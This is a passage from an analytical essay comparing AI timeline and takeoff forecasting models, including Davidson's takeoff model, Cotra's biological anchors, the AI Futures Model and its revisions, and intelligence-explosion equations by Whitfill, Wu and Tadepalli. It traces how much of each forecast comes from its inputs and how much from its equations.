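The inputs in these cases reinforce each other. The conservative case needs about 500 times as much effective compute for full automation as the central case. That would delay full automation by 2.5 years if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, but by more than seven years at the conservative case's eventual rate of about 2.25-fold a year.

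The forecaster worked out the growth paths behind these three dates in spreadsheets, because the online model made fine adjustments difficult. The spreadsheets left out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation. The forecaster thought this made little difference, because AI contributes little before then in the model. But the late-2028 result comes from the model itself, so it is better evidence of how new inputs change the output of Davidson's equations. It also agrees with the AI Futures Project's range for the updated model, the late 2020s or early 2030s.

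The new inputs changed the length of takeoff much less than the date. Going from 20 to 100 percent automation took about four years with the old inputs and two to three with the new ones.

#### An input that the past cannot check

The forecaster left the returns to software research (r) at 1.25. At that value, research inputs had to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce threefold software progress a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. But an r of 2 with inputs growing 1.7-fold a year would fit the same record equally well.

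The two settings lead to very different futures once AI is doing the research. If cumulative research effort rises tenfold, software becomes about 18 times as efficient with r at 1.25 and 100 times as efficient with r at 2. Fitting the model to past software progress therefore does little to settle how fast takeoff will be without a good measurement of how quickly research effort grew.

### Biological anchors by hand

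Redoing the central calculation in Cotra's model with the new growth rate of 12-fold a year, instead of 2.5-fold, cuts the time needed to close the gap between GPT-4 and Cotra's median requirement from 28 years to ten. The gap is 11 orders of magnitude. Counting from 2023, the date moves from roughly 2050, Cotra's original median, to 2033.

The gap of 11 orders of magnitude is based on an estimate that GPT-4 took 10^24 FLOP to train. The forecaster who reran Davidson's model put the figure at about 3 × 10^25, which shrinks the gap to 9.5 orders of magnitude and moves the earlier date to 2032. This 30-fold correction changes the date by a little over a year, compared with 17 years for the new growth rate.

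This is only a rough substitute for rerunning the full model, which has a wide distribution of requirements and does not assume spending can grow at the same rate forever. But it suggests that Cotra's date was late mainly because of the growth rate.

### The AI Futures Model with different authors' inputs

The builders of the AI Futures Model disagree about its inputs, and anyone can enter one builder's numbers in place of another's. In April 2026 a reader asked what explained the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Lifland answered by starting from Kokotajlo's median inputs and replacing two of them, as a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog records:

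| Inputs | Automated Coder (AC) |
|---|---|
| All Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Time horizons now double every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| AC also needs a time horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year | December 2029 |
| All Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two inputs explain the whole 17-month difference between the two runs, and the effects of the rest nearly cancel out. The most important input is the required time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI must complete 80 percent of the time before it can replace a company's coders.

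Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree over that input partly because they disagree about what it means. Lifland thinks Kokotajlo accepts a less reliable AI as an Automated Coder, and that the two count time differently for projects many people work on in parallel. A project that occupies 100 coders for a year could count as one year or as 100. If they agreed on how to count, the gap between 1 and 125 years might shrink without either changing their mind about AI.

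The effect of this input also depends on the equations. Raising it from 1 year to 125 adds about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. In the model it adds only 14 months, mostly because the doublings get faster. With steady doublings, the same disagreement over the input would change the result by more than twice as much.

These runs set every input to its median, while the published forecasts also include personal judgment. Lifland attributed much of the remaining disagreement to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that the progress of coding agents is leading to AC in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland doesn't share that feeling.

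#### New data and disputed data

Inputs can change quickly. In December 2025 both forecasters thought that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. By April they had switched to 4 and 4.5 months, which the AI Futures Project attributes to a new version of METR's measurements and results for three new AI systems. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by one of those systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As a result, Kokotajlo's median date for AC moved more than a year earlier. The shorter doubling times follow from measurements, but the shorter required horizon is a judgment about how much more AI needs to improve.

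The measurements themselves are disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or a little over five doublings. If a model starts from the shorter horizons with no other changes, a steady trend of 4 to 4.5 months per doubling reaches any given horizon 20 to 24 months later.

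Leaving everything else alone may be a mistake, though. If real work is messier than METR's tasks, the horizon required for AC might also be shorter when measured on real work, which would make the delay smaller. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-based extrapolation. If that continues, correcting the doubling time matters more, and the delay could be much longer than two years.

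#### Forecasting from uplift

The August 2026 version of the model can use coding uplift instead of time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explain this with a simpler formula in which the extra speed from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI now makes coding twice as fast, the extra speed doubles every five months, and AC arrives when coding is 20 times as fast. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

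The first row below is their result. The others put different values that they discuss into the same formula, again counting from August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

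Present uplift makes the largest difference of the three inputs, and it is the only one researchers could in principle measure today. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks understates the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Measuring uplift better would narrow this range a lot, while settling whether AC means a 20-fold or a 32-fold speed-up would change the date by only four months.

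Kokotajlo was struck that the full model gave nearly the same date whether it used time horizons, uplift or company revenue, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence that the date does not depend on the quirks of one data series. But the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift formula before setting the uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same equations, so an error in the equations would affect all three.

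### Is the shape of a trend an input?

In December 2025 Kokotajlo tested a change to the model's usual assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last. The AI Futures Project reports that a purely exponential trend, in which every doubling takes the same amount, moved AC five years later, to 2034. Keeping the exponential trend but using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought AC back to 2030.

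Kokotajlo was unsure about both results. The four-month pace might be temporary, because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from 2024 and can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute. He also doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed. Someone who believes in an exponential trend probably has a different idea of what a long time horizon means, and so might choose a different horizon for AC.

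Whether this test changed an input or the structure is a real question. Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s.

With T at 5.5 months, the time for 15 doublings changes smoothly with s, as it would with any other input. But the time for an unlimited number of doublings does not:

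| s | Time for 15 doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44 months | 55 months |
| 0.01 | 77 months | 46 years |
| 0 | 83 months | Never |

Changing s from 0.01 to 0 only slightly changes a forecast of AC if AC requires 15 more doublings. But if the forecast event requires AI to outperform people on tasks of any length, the same change determines whether the event ever happens.

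It is reasonable to call the shape an input when rerunning the AI Futures Model, because the user can change it without changing the equations. METR's simple extrapolation has no such setting and assumes steady doublings over time, so when the two are compared, the difference in shape looks like a difference in model structure. The organisers of a comparison could avoid an argument about labels by first setting s to zero in the AI Futures Model and reporting that step separately. Given Kokotajlo's doubt, they should also let forecasters revise the horizon required for AC at that step, and publish the result with and without the revision.

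### One formula for productivity growth

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years comes from a short formula. The gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu took about 20 percent of tasks to be exposed to AI and 23 percent of those to be profitable to automate within ten years. AI then saves 27 percent of labour costs, which are 57 percent of total costs:

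0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071.

In 2024 the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put values from their own reading of the research into this formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. Acemoglu's figure is equivalent to about 0.07 points a year, which is at the bottom of their range and about a tenth of their median.

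No single input can explain a tenfold gap. Even if all tasks were exposed to AI, the gain would be five times Acemoglu's, and the other inputs have less room to rise. Moderate increases in several inputs can explain it, because their effects multiply. If 60 percent of tasks are exposed, half of those are profitable to automate and the saving is 40 percent (illustrative values), the gain over ten years is 6.8 percent, close to what Aghion and Bunel's median implies.

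The share of exposed tasks that companies will find profitable to automate is probably the least certain of these numbers, because it depends on what AI will cost and be able to do years from now. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from research on computer vision, which may be a poor guide to AI agents that write software.

### What the equations rule out

Acemoglu's formula also has a maximum. If AI affected every task, automating all of them were profitable and labour costs fell to zero, productivity would rise by 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year over ten years. No inputs can make the formula produce explosive growth, because it leaves out any effect of AI on research or investment. Aghion and Bunel's recalculation shows that inputs account for a tenfold disagreement among people who accept the formula, but it can't show whether the formula is good.

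The Full Takeoff Model has a similar gap. It includes a one-year delay before new chip designs enter production but no delay for training a new AI system, so better algorithms improve AI immediately. A user who thinks training takes months cannot enter that number. The AI Futures Project's model had the same gap until August 2026, so varying the inputs of the earlier version could not show how much training time slows takeoff.

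Sometimes a rerun hints that the equations are wrong. The AI Futures Model had given very low odds to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report, so either the right inputs were in an unlikely part of the distribution or the model was missing something. More extreme inputs could probably make the model fit, but they would also change its forecasts for later years, and could make them worse if the equations are wrong.

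The reruns show that changing the inputs alone can move a forecast by a decade. They don't measure the effect of changing the model's equations, which could also be large. With the same 12-fold growth, a different model's forecast might also have moved from 2040 to the late 2020s, or it might have started at another date and hardly moved.

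## Replacing one timeline model with another

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, which has different equations and inputs. The new model's forecast for the superhuman coder was about five years later, and the group estimated how much each change contributed to the difference.

According to the AI Futures Project, the old model gives January 2027 and the new one December 2031. The two dates are fairly comparable because they concern the same milestone and each comes from a single run with Lifland's median inputs.

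Some newspapers compared mismatched figures, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They set 2027, the year the group had thought most likely, against the new model's result with median inputs, and they treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's results did. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland had already forecast later dates than the old model gave, to allow for the chance that it was wrong.

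The gap also depends on which version of the old model is used. The January 2027 date assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. With steady doublings, the old model gives September 2028, which cuts the gap to a little over three years. The group chose the accelerating version for its breakdown because the new model's median settings also assume acceleration.

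### Two years of inputs and three of structure

The group's breakdown has four parts, all approximate:

| Change | Delay | First sorting |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Input |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce | 1 year | Input |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure |
| Experiment compute added as something research needs | 1 year | Structure |

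This attributes two years to inputs and three to structure, which fits the group's conclusion that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Evidence in the narrow sense contributed only about 0.6 years, because time horizons at 80 percent reliability had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. Most of the other 1.4 years of input changes came from the forecasters revising their estimates and projections.

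Some of the input changes soon went out of date. The old model's median doubling time for time horizons was 4.5 months, and by December 2025 Lifland had lengthened it to 5.5. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had gone back to 4.5 months, which removed this difference between the old and new inputs but left the new equations in place.

### The two years from research automation

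The two-year item is the hardest to classify because it combines several changes. One corrects for diminishing returns, which the old model left out by implicitly setting β to zero. The others concern how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives.

The old model needed a speed-up for every stage between the present and the superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates were 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. Lifland intended the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus 1, to grow by a constant percentage with each step of progress. It would then go from 0.1 to 7.5, and the speed-up at the halfway point would be

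1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code applied the constant percentage to the whole speed-up instead, which gives

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

At the halfway point, AI research in the model therefore ran 64 percent faster than Lifland had intended. A physicist who blogs as titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards, which produced speed-up factors below 1 for past years, as if early AI tools had slowed researchers down. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), fixing this bug alone made the old model's median date nine months later.

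The bug explains half of the difference in early speed-ups between the old and new models, and the choice of interpolation explains the other half. Even the curve Lifland intended gives larger speed-ups before the superhuman coder arrives than the new model does. The new model calculates the speed-up from the share of coding tasks AI can do and how much experiments limit research.

The group does not say how the two years divide between lower speed-ups and diminishing returns. If the bug was worth nine months here too, the choice of interpolation was worth another nine, which leaves six months for diminishing returns. The five years then divide like this:

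| Source of the delay | Years |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 |
| Coding error | 0.75 |
| Diminishing returns, which could count as input or structure | 0.5 |
| Structure: interpolation and experiment compute | 1.75 |

Structure now accounts for between 1.75 and 2.25 years, about the same as inputs. This estimate is rough because the nine months is a shift in the median of many simulations, while the five-year breakdown compares single runs. The one-year items could also differ if the group made the changes in another order, because slower compute growth causes a longer delay in a model where experiments need compute.

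A coding error should have its own category, because it doesn't reflect a disagreement about AI. Nobody believed the speed-up would be 3.06 at the halfway point. Anyone comparing two models should fix the known errors in both before attributing the remaining gap to inputs or structure.

In this case that would have removed much of the gap. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Addressing everything they raised and making a few smaller improvements moved the old model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The new model's median is about five years later than the old model's original median, so the repairs had already closed nearly half the gap. However, some of those repairs changed equations, and they probably overlap with items in the five-year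 breakdown.

### How far the assumed curve fixed the answer

titotal's most serious criticism concerned the shape of the time-horizon curve. In the accelerating version of the old model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time, before counting any help from AI. An unlimited number of doublings then takes

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The present time horizon does not appear in this calculation. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, but it would reach an infinite horizon on the same date if it started from 15 nanoseconds. titotal concluded that the choice of curve mostly determined the result. The original model also treated the 10 percent as certain, although the result depended heavily on it.

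The AI Futures Project replied that a user who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time. It argued that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it must take longer at shorter horizons. The whole curve should therefore shift later.

This makes a large difference in the extreme case. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, and if earlier doublings take longer, they take about 160 years in total. The reply also matters for realistic corrections. Suppose the true horizon is a quarter of the measured one, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of full-time work, or ten doublings above 15 minutes. Lowering the starting horizon alone delays the superhuman coder by three months, while shifting the curve delays it by almost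 11 months.

So the reply resolves the paradox about nanoseconds, but users have to know to change two inputs together. It also doesn't settle whether the curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and they matched the past about equally well, so the data could not show which was better. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

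The group agrees that the data are weak evidence and relies mainly on two other arguments. The first is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If developers can build such an AI with finite effective compute, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that gets better at these skills improves on many long tasks at once.

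Neither argument determines when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate both without looking at what the answers implied for the model. The estimates suggested that each doubling takes about 7 percent less effective compute than the last as horizons grow from hours to weeks, and about 30 percent less as they grow from weeks to years. Lifland tried other curves but found none that was as simple and fitted these intuitions better, so the new model kept the old form, which uses a single percentage throughout, with a median of 8 percent.

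The shape of the curve may matter even more in the new model. Switching to steady doublings moved the old model's date by 20 months. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the same switch moved the date for the Automated Coder (AC) by five years. The two tests used different settings and milestones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the old model assumed large speed-ups from AI, which would have shortened the wait for later doublings even if they got no easier. With smaller speed-ups, the forecast depends more on the curve.

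### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

The August 2026 revision made the model less dependent on this curve. The AI Futures Project now estimates the effective compute that AC requires in three ways, which it calls anchors:

- Time horizon: the forecaster chooses the horizon that AC requires, and the model extends METR's trend to find the effective compute at which AI reaches it.
- Revenue: the forecaster chooses the annual revenue the leading AI developer would have when AC arrives, and the model extends the relationship between capability and revenue.
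- Coding uplift: the forecaster enters the present uplift and how fast it is growing. These determine how coding automation develops in the model, and so the point at which AI can replace the coders.

The model runs separately with each anchor and combines the results using weights that each forecaster chooses. The group gives uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but people disagree less about how large it would be when AC arrives.

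#### What the simple uplift formula assumes

In the group's simple uplift formula, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's inputs (an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC), the formula gives May 2028 as the date for AC.

Subtracting 1 has a large effect on the date, as it did in the bug. At an uplift of 2, extra speed that doubles every five months makes total coding speed grow at a rate that would double it every ten months. If total speed kept growing at that rate, going from 2 to 20 would take 3.3 doublings, or 33 months. AC would then arrive in May 2029, a year later than when 1 is subtracted, although both calculations start from the same uplift and the same current growth. Subtracting 1 is more natural when uplift is small, because it never implies that past AI tools slowed coders down. When uplift is 10 or 20, it is less clear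 which quantity will grow steadily.

The full model gives an earlier date than either calculation. With Kokotajlo's settings and the uplift anchor alone, its median for AC was October 2027. The full model typically has an uplift of 32 at AC, and entering 32 in the simple formula gives September 2028, 11 months later. Uplift minus 1 would have to double in under three months on average, instead of five, for uplift to reach 32 by October 2027. In the full model the doublings get faster as AC approaches, partly because AI speeds up the research that improves it. The 11-month gap is a rough measure of how much the extra equations matter when the starting data are the same, though some of it may come from comparing a single calculation with the median of many simulations.

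The revision also corrected something close to double counting. The model uses recent progress to estimate how much capability each increase in effective compute brings. The earlier version set the growth of effective compute at the rate people would achieve without AI, although AI was already helping. It therefore overestimated the capability gained from each increase, then added AI's help when projecting future progress. This made the predicted arrival of AC too early, and the error would have grown as AI's contribution grew.

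#### Are the three anchors independent?

Kokotajlo described the three methods as independent, and they gave nearly the same date for AC. Some of the measurements are independent. Employees who exaggerate how much AI helps them can distort the uplift estimate, but not METR's tests or a company's revenue. A customer boom could raise revenue without improving AI's ability to code.

The anchors share other sources of error, though. Anthropic's systems strongly influence all three. Its employee surveys informed the uplift estimates, its models helped set the recent trend in time horizons, and its coding product, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after release. If much of the recent progress came from a temporary cause, such as the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, all three anchors would give dates that are too early. The anchors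 also use the same projections of compute and staff, which the group had not updated since December. Halstead, one of the three forecasters, expected more investment in computing than those projections assume.

Suppose that the date from each method has a typical error of one year. If the errors are independent, averaging three methods reduces the error to about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it only falls to about 11 months. (Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation.)

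The choice of inputs also links the anchors. The leading company's sales had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI benchmarks that was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow, and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. If AC required, for illustration, 100 times present revenue, sales would reach that level in two years at tenfold annual growth and in nearly three at fivefold. Choices like this give a forecaster enough room to make the methods agree without intending to.

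The group reports similar dates from all three methods, but later in 2026 its three forecasters' medians for AC still spanned 26 months. Those medians include adjustments made outside the model. Even so, the dates seem to depend more on who chooses the inputs than on whether the inputs describe time horizons, uplift or revenue.

Kokotajlo also considered a fourth method, which assumes that events will keep unfolding at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. It gave a date of mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved the forecast one month earlier in response. *AI 2027* came from the same group and drew on many of the same ideas about coding automation, so this method isn't fully independent either.

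### Adding the time to train a new model

The December replacement had already slowed takeoff. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research typically took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times in the new model if research taste is the only thing improving. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old estimate came from working backwards from a guess about how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next. For the new one, the group looked at how quickly AI had gone from below-average to top human performance on a variety of measures.

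Very slow takeoffs also became less likely, because the new model lets the supply of compute grow. That model still gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

The August 2026 revision slowed the modeled takeoff again, because better algorithms now improve the AI doing the research only after a training run.

A simplified calculation shows why this affects fast takeoffs most. Suppose that the first step of progress takes six months, and that every step now needs an extra two months of training (both illustrative):

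| Length of each step relative to the last | Five steps without training time | Five steps with training time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 27 months | 60% |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 55 months | 22% |

Without training time, an unlimited number of steps at a ratio of 0.7 would fit into 20 months. With training time included, ten steps take 39 months, and no step can be shorter than two months. Progress can then become infinitely fast by a finite date only if training time also shrinks towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets the same condition for the time around the feedback loop.

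The effect was milder in the full model, where the AI Futures Project reports a somewhat slower takeoff with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings. The simplified calculation probably exaggerates the delay, since researchers can keep working while a new model trains.

The group made the change while studying policies for slowing AI development, because a model that simulates training runs can also estimate what happens when a government limits their compute. The change would have had the same effect on takeoff forecasts if someone had noticed the omission earlier, and Halstead suspected that the model leaves out other similar delays. To allow for them, Halstead gave each simulation a 25 percent chance that getting from AC to an AI at least as good as top experts would take six months or longer, however short a time the equations gave. Halstead also shortened many of the slowest takeoffs,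 because the model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing chips.

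## Giving the same data to different equations for AI research

When the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model, it changed the inputs and equations together, which made their effects hard to separate. Separating them is easier with the standard research equation because it is short. Researchers can keep the same data on software progress and research staff, change one part of the equation, and see whether it still predicts a software intelligence explosion.

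By Tadepalli's numbers, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. As logarithmic growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives returns to research (r) of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for an explosion in the standard equation.

Recent papers have changed how the equation handles the compute that experiments need, the tasks AI cannot yet do, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and the time each round of improvement takes.

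### When research also needs experiments

In the standard equation, more AI researchers always mean faster progress, even if they have no additional chips for testing their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead give research two inputs, which are labour L (from people or AI) and experiment compute K. Research effort is then

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

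The weight γ reflects how much compute matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Better software increases L, because the same chips run more AI researchers, but K stays fixed. Written with the λ and β of the standard equation, an explosion requires:

- r > 1 if σ is above 1, because enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.
- r > 1/(1−γ) if σ is exactly 1.
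- β < 0 if σ is below 1, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier to find.

If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

#### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should use σ percent more compute per employee.

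This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, companies use six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are therefore easy to substitute for each other, and the condition for an explosion is the usual r > 1.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the second input from compute to the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its newest models. That number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. If a company trains models with ten times as much computation, the same research compute allows a tenth as many experiments. This gave an estimated σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

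The estimates differ so much because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the same years, companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If the input is compute, companies were buying more of something that was getting cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If the input is frontier experiments, companies were spending more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without it.

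The robustness checks are less reassuring than they first appear. The table gives some of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

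Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But with the alternative compute prices, even the first specification gives an estimate below 1 (0.89), which rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

The frontier-experiment estimates have a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcounts moved with wages and compute prices. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

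There is also some evidence against the first specification. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question.

#### The middle case, and cheaper experiments

Setting σ to exactly 1 rules out an explosion on Tadepalli's numbers. Tadepalli cites figures in which compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. With γ at two thirds, the threshold for an explosion rises, and r would have to exceed 3. Counting experiment compute as an input also raises the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, so the same software progress gives a lower r of 0.80.

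The lower estimate matters even when labour and compute replace each other easily. The threshold is still 1, and r is either above it (1.07) or below it (0.80), depending on whether the historical growth in experiments counts as a research input.

In a later comment, Whitfill worked out what happens if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as well as providing more AI labour. AI labour and experiments then each have their own returns to research. If both returns are high enough, an explosion follows whatever the value of σ. The elasticity only matters when one return is high enough and the other is not. In that case, the faster-growing input can sustain an explosion by itself if σ is above 1, but the slower one holds it back if σ is below 1.

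Whether this makes an intelligence explosion possible after all depends on how large the experiments have to be. A company that keeps testing ideas on models of the same ability can run more tests as software improves. But in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor, so the number of frontier experiments the company can run doesn't change.

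### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

In Tadepalli's model, the scarce input is human work on tasks that AI can't do. The standard equation treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks that's implausible and models two kinds of progress separately.

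Efficiency ν is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can perform. Capability α is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Both depend on the level of technology A:

ν = cA^η and 1 − α = A^(−μ).

The exponents η and μ measure how strongly efficiency and capability respond to better technology. If L is the number of human researchers and X is the amount of AI labour, in researcher-equivalents, total research can't exceed either

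L + X or L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Research is limited by the total supply of labour and by the tasks that only people can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 9,000, with σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research cannot exceed the work of about 5,900 people, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90 percent, that limit rises to more than 360,000, but the company still has only 10,000 researcher-equivalents. Further gains in capability would only spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

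An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β).

Both have to be above 1, and the smaller one determines how quickly progress accelerates in the long run. At 1.07, progress accelerates very slowly, and each doubling of cumulative research (adjusted for duplicated effort) eventually raises the growth rate by about 5 percent.

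Tadepalli's model uses a σ of 0.61, which comes from *GATE*. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, that value would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find. The same value has different implications because Whitfill and Wu hold their bottleneck, experiment compute, fixed forever, whereas in Tadepalli's model AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do. The two elasticities also measure different things, and nobody has directly estimated the one Tadepalli needs.

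#### Estimating the two returns

The efficiency return is the r of 1.07 from above. Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 a year is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree badly. The last column shows what r would be if each were correct, with the same growth in research staff:

| What the estimate covers | Growth a year | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
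| Computation needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computation needed for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the first row concerns how efficiently AI runs, which determines the number of AI researchers. It covers a short period and a small set of open models, so Tadepalli added the three estimates for training. The last of these is low because it excludes improvements that help more as models get larger. Dropping it and scaling up the other weights would raise r from 1.07 to 1.26. Whether to drop it is hard to decide, because a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without growth in physical compute, and it is unclear how much the excluded improvements would then contribute.

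The choice of workforce matters at least as much. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing by that figure would give an r of about 4.4. The right choice depends on whether a leading company's progress comes mainly from its own staff or also from everyone else's discoveries.

For capability, Tadepalli's calculation is

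r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45,

with small differences from rounding. The 1.93 is the annual growth rate of METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for 46 percent of that growth and computing power for the rest, according to the study Tadepalli relies on. The 1.31 describes how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

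The least well supported of these numbers is probably the 1.31, which Tadepalli fitted to 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours but no more than 18.5. The model extrapolates from these tasks to projects lasting months. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers the 1.31 to 0.52 and r_C to 1.37. Setting σ to 0 instead lowers r_C to 1.35. Making both changes lowers r_C to 0.53, which would prevent an explosion.

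#### What the simulations show

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

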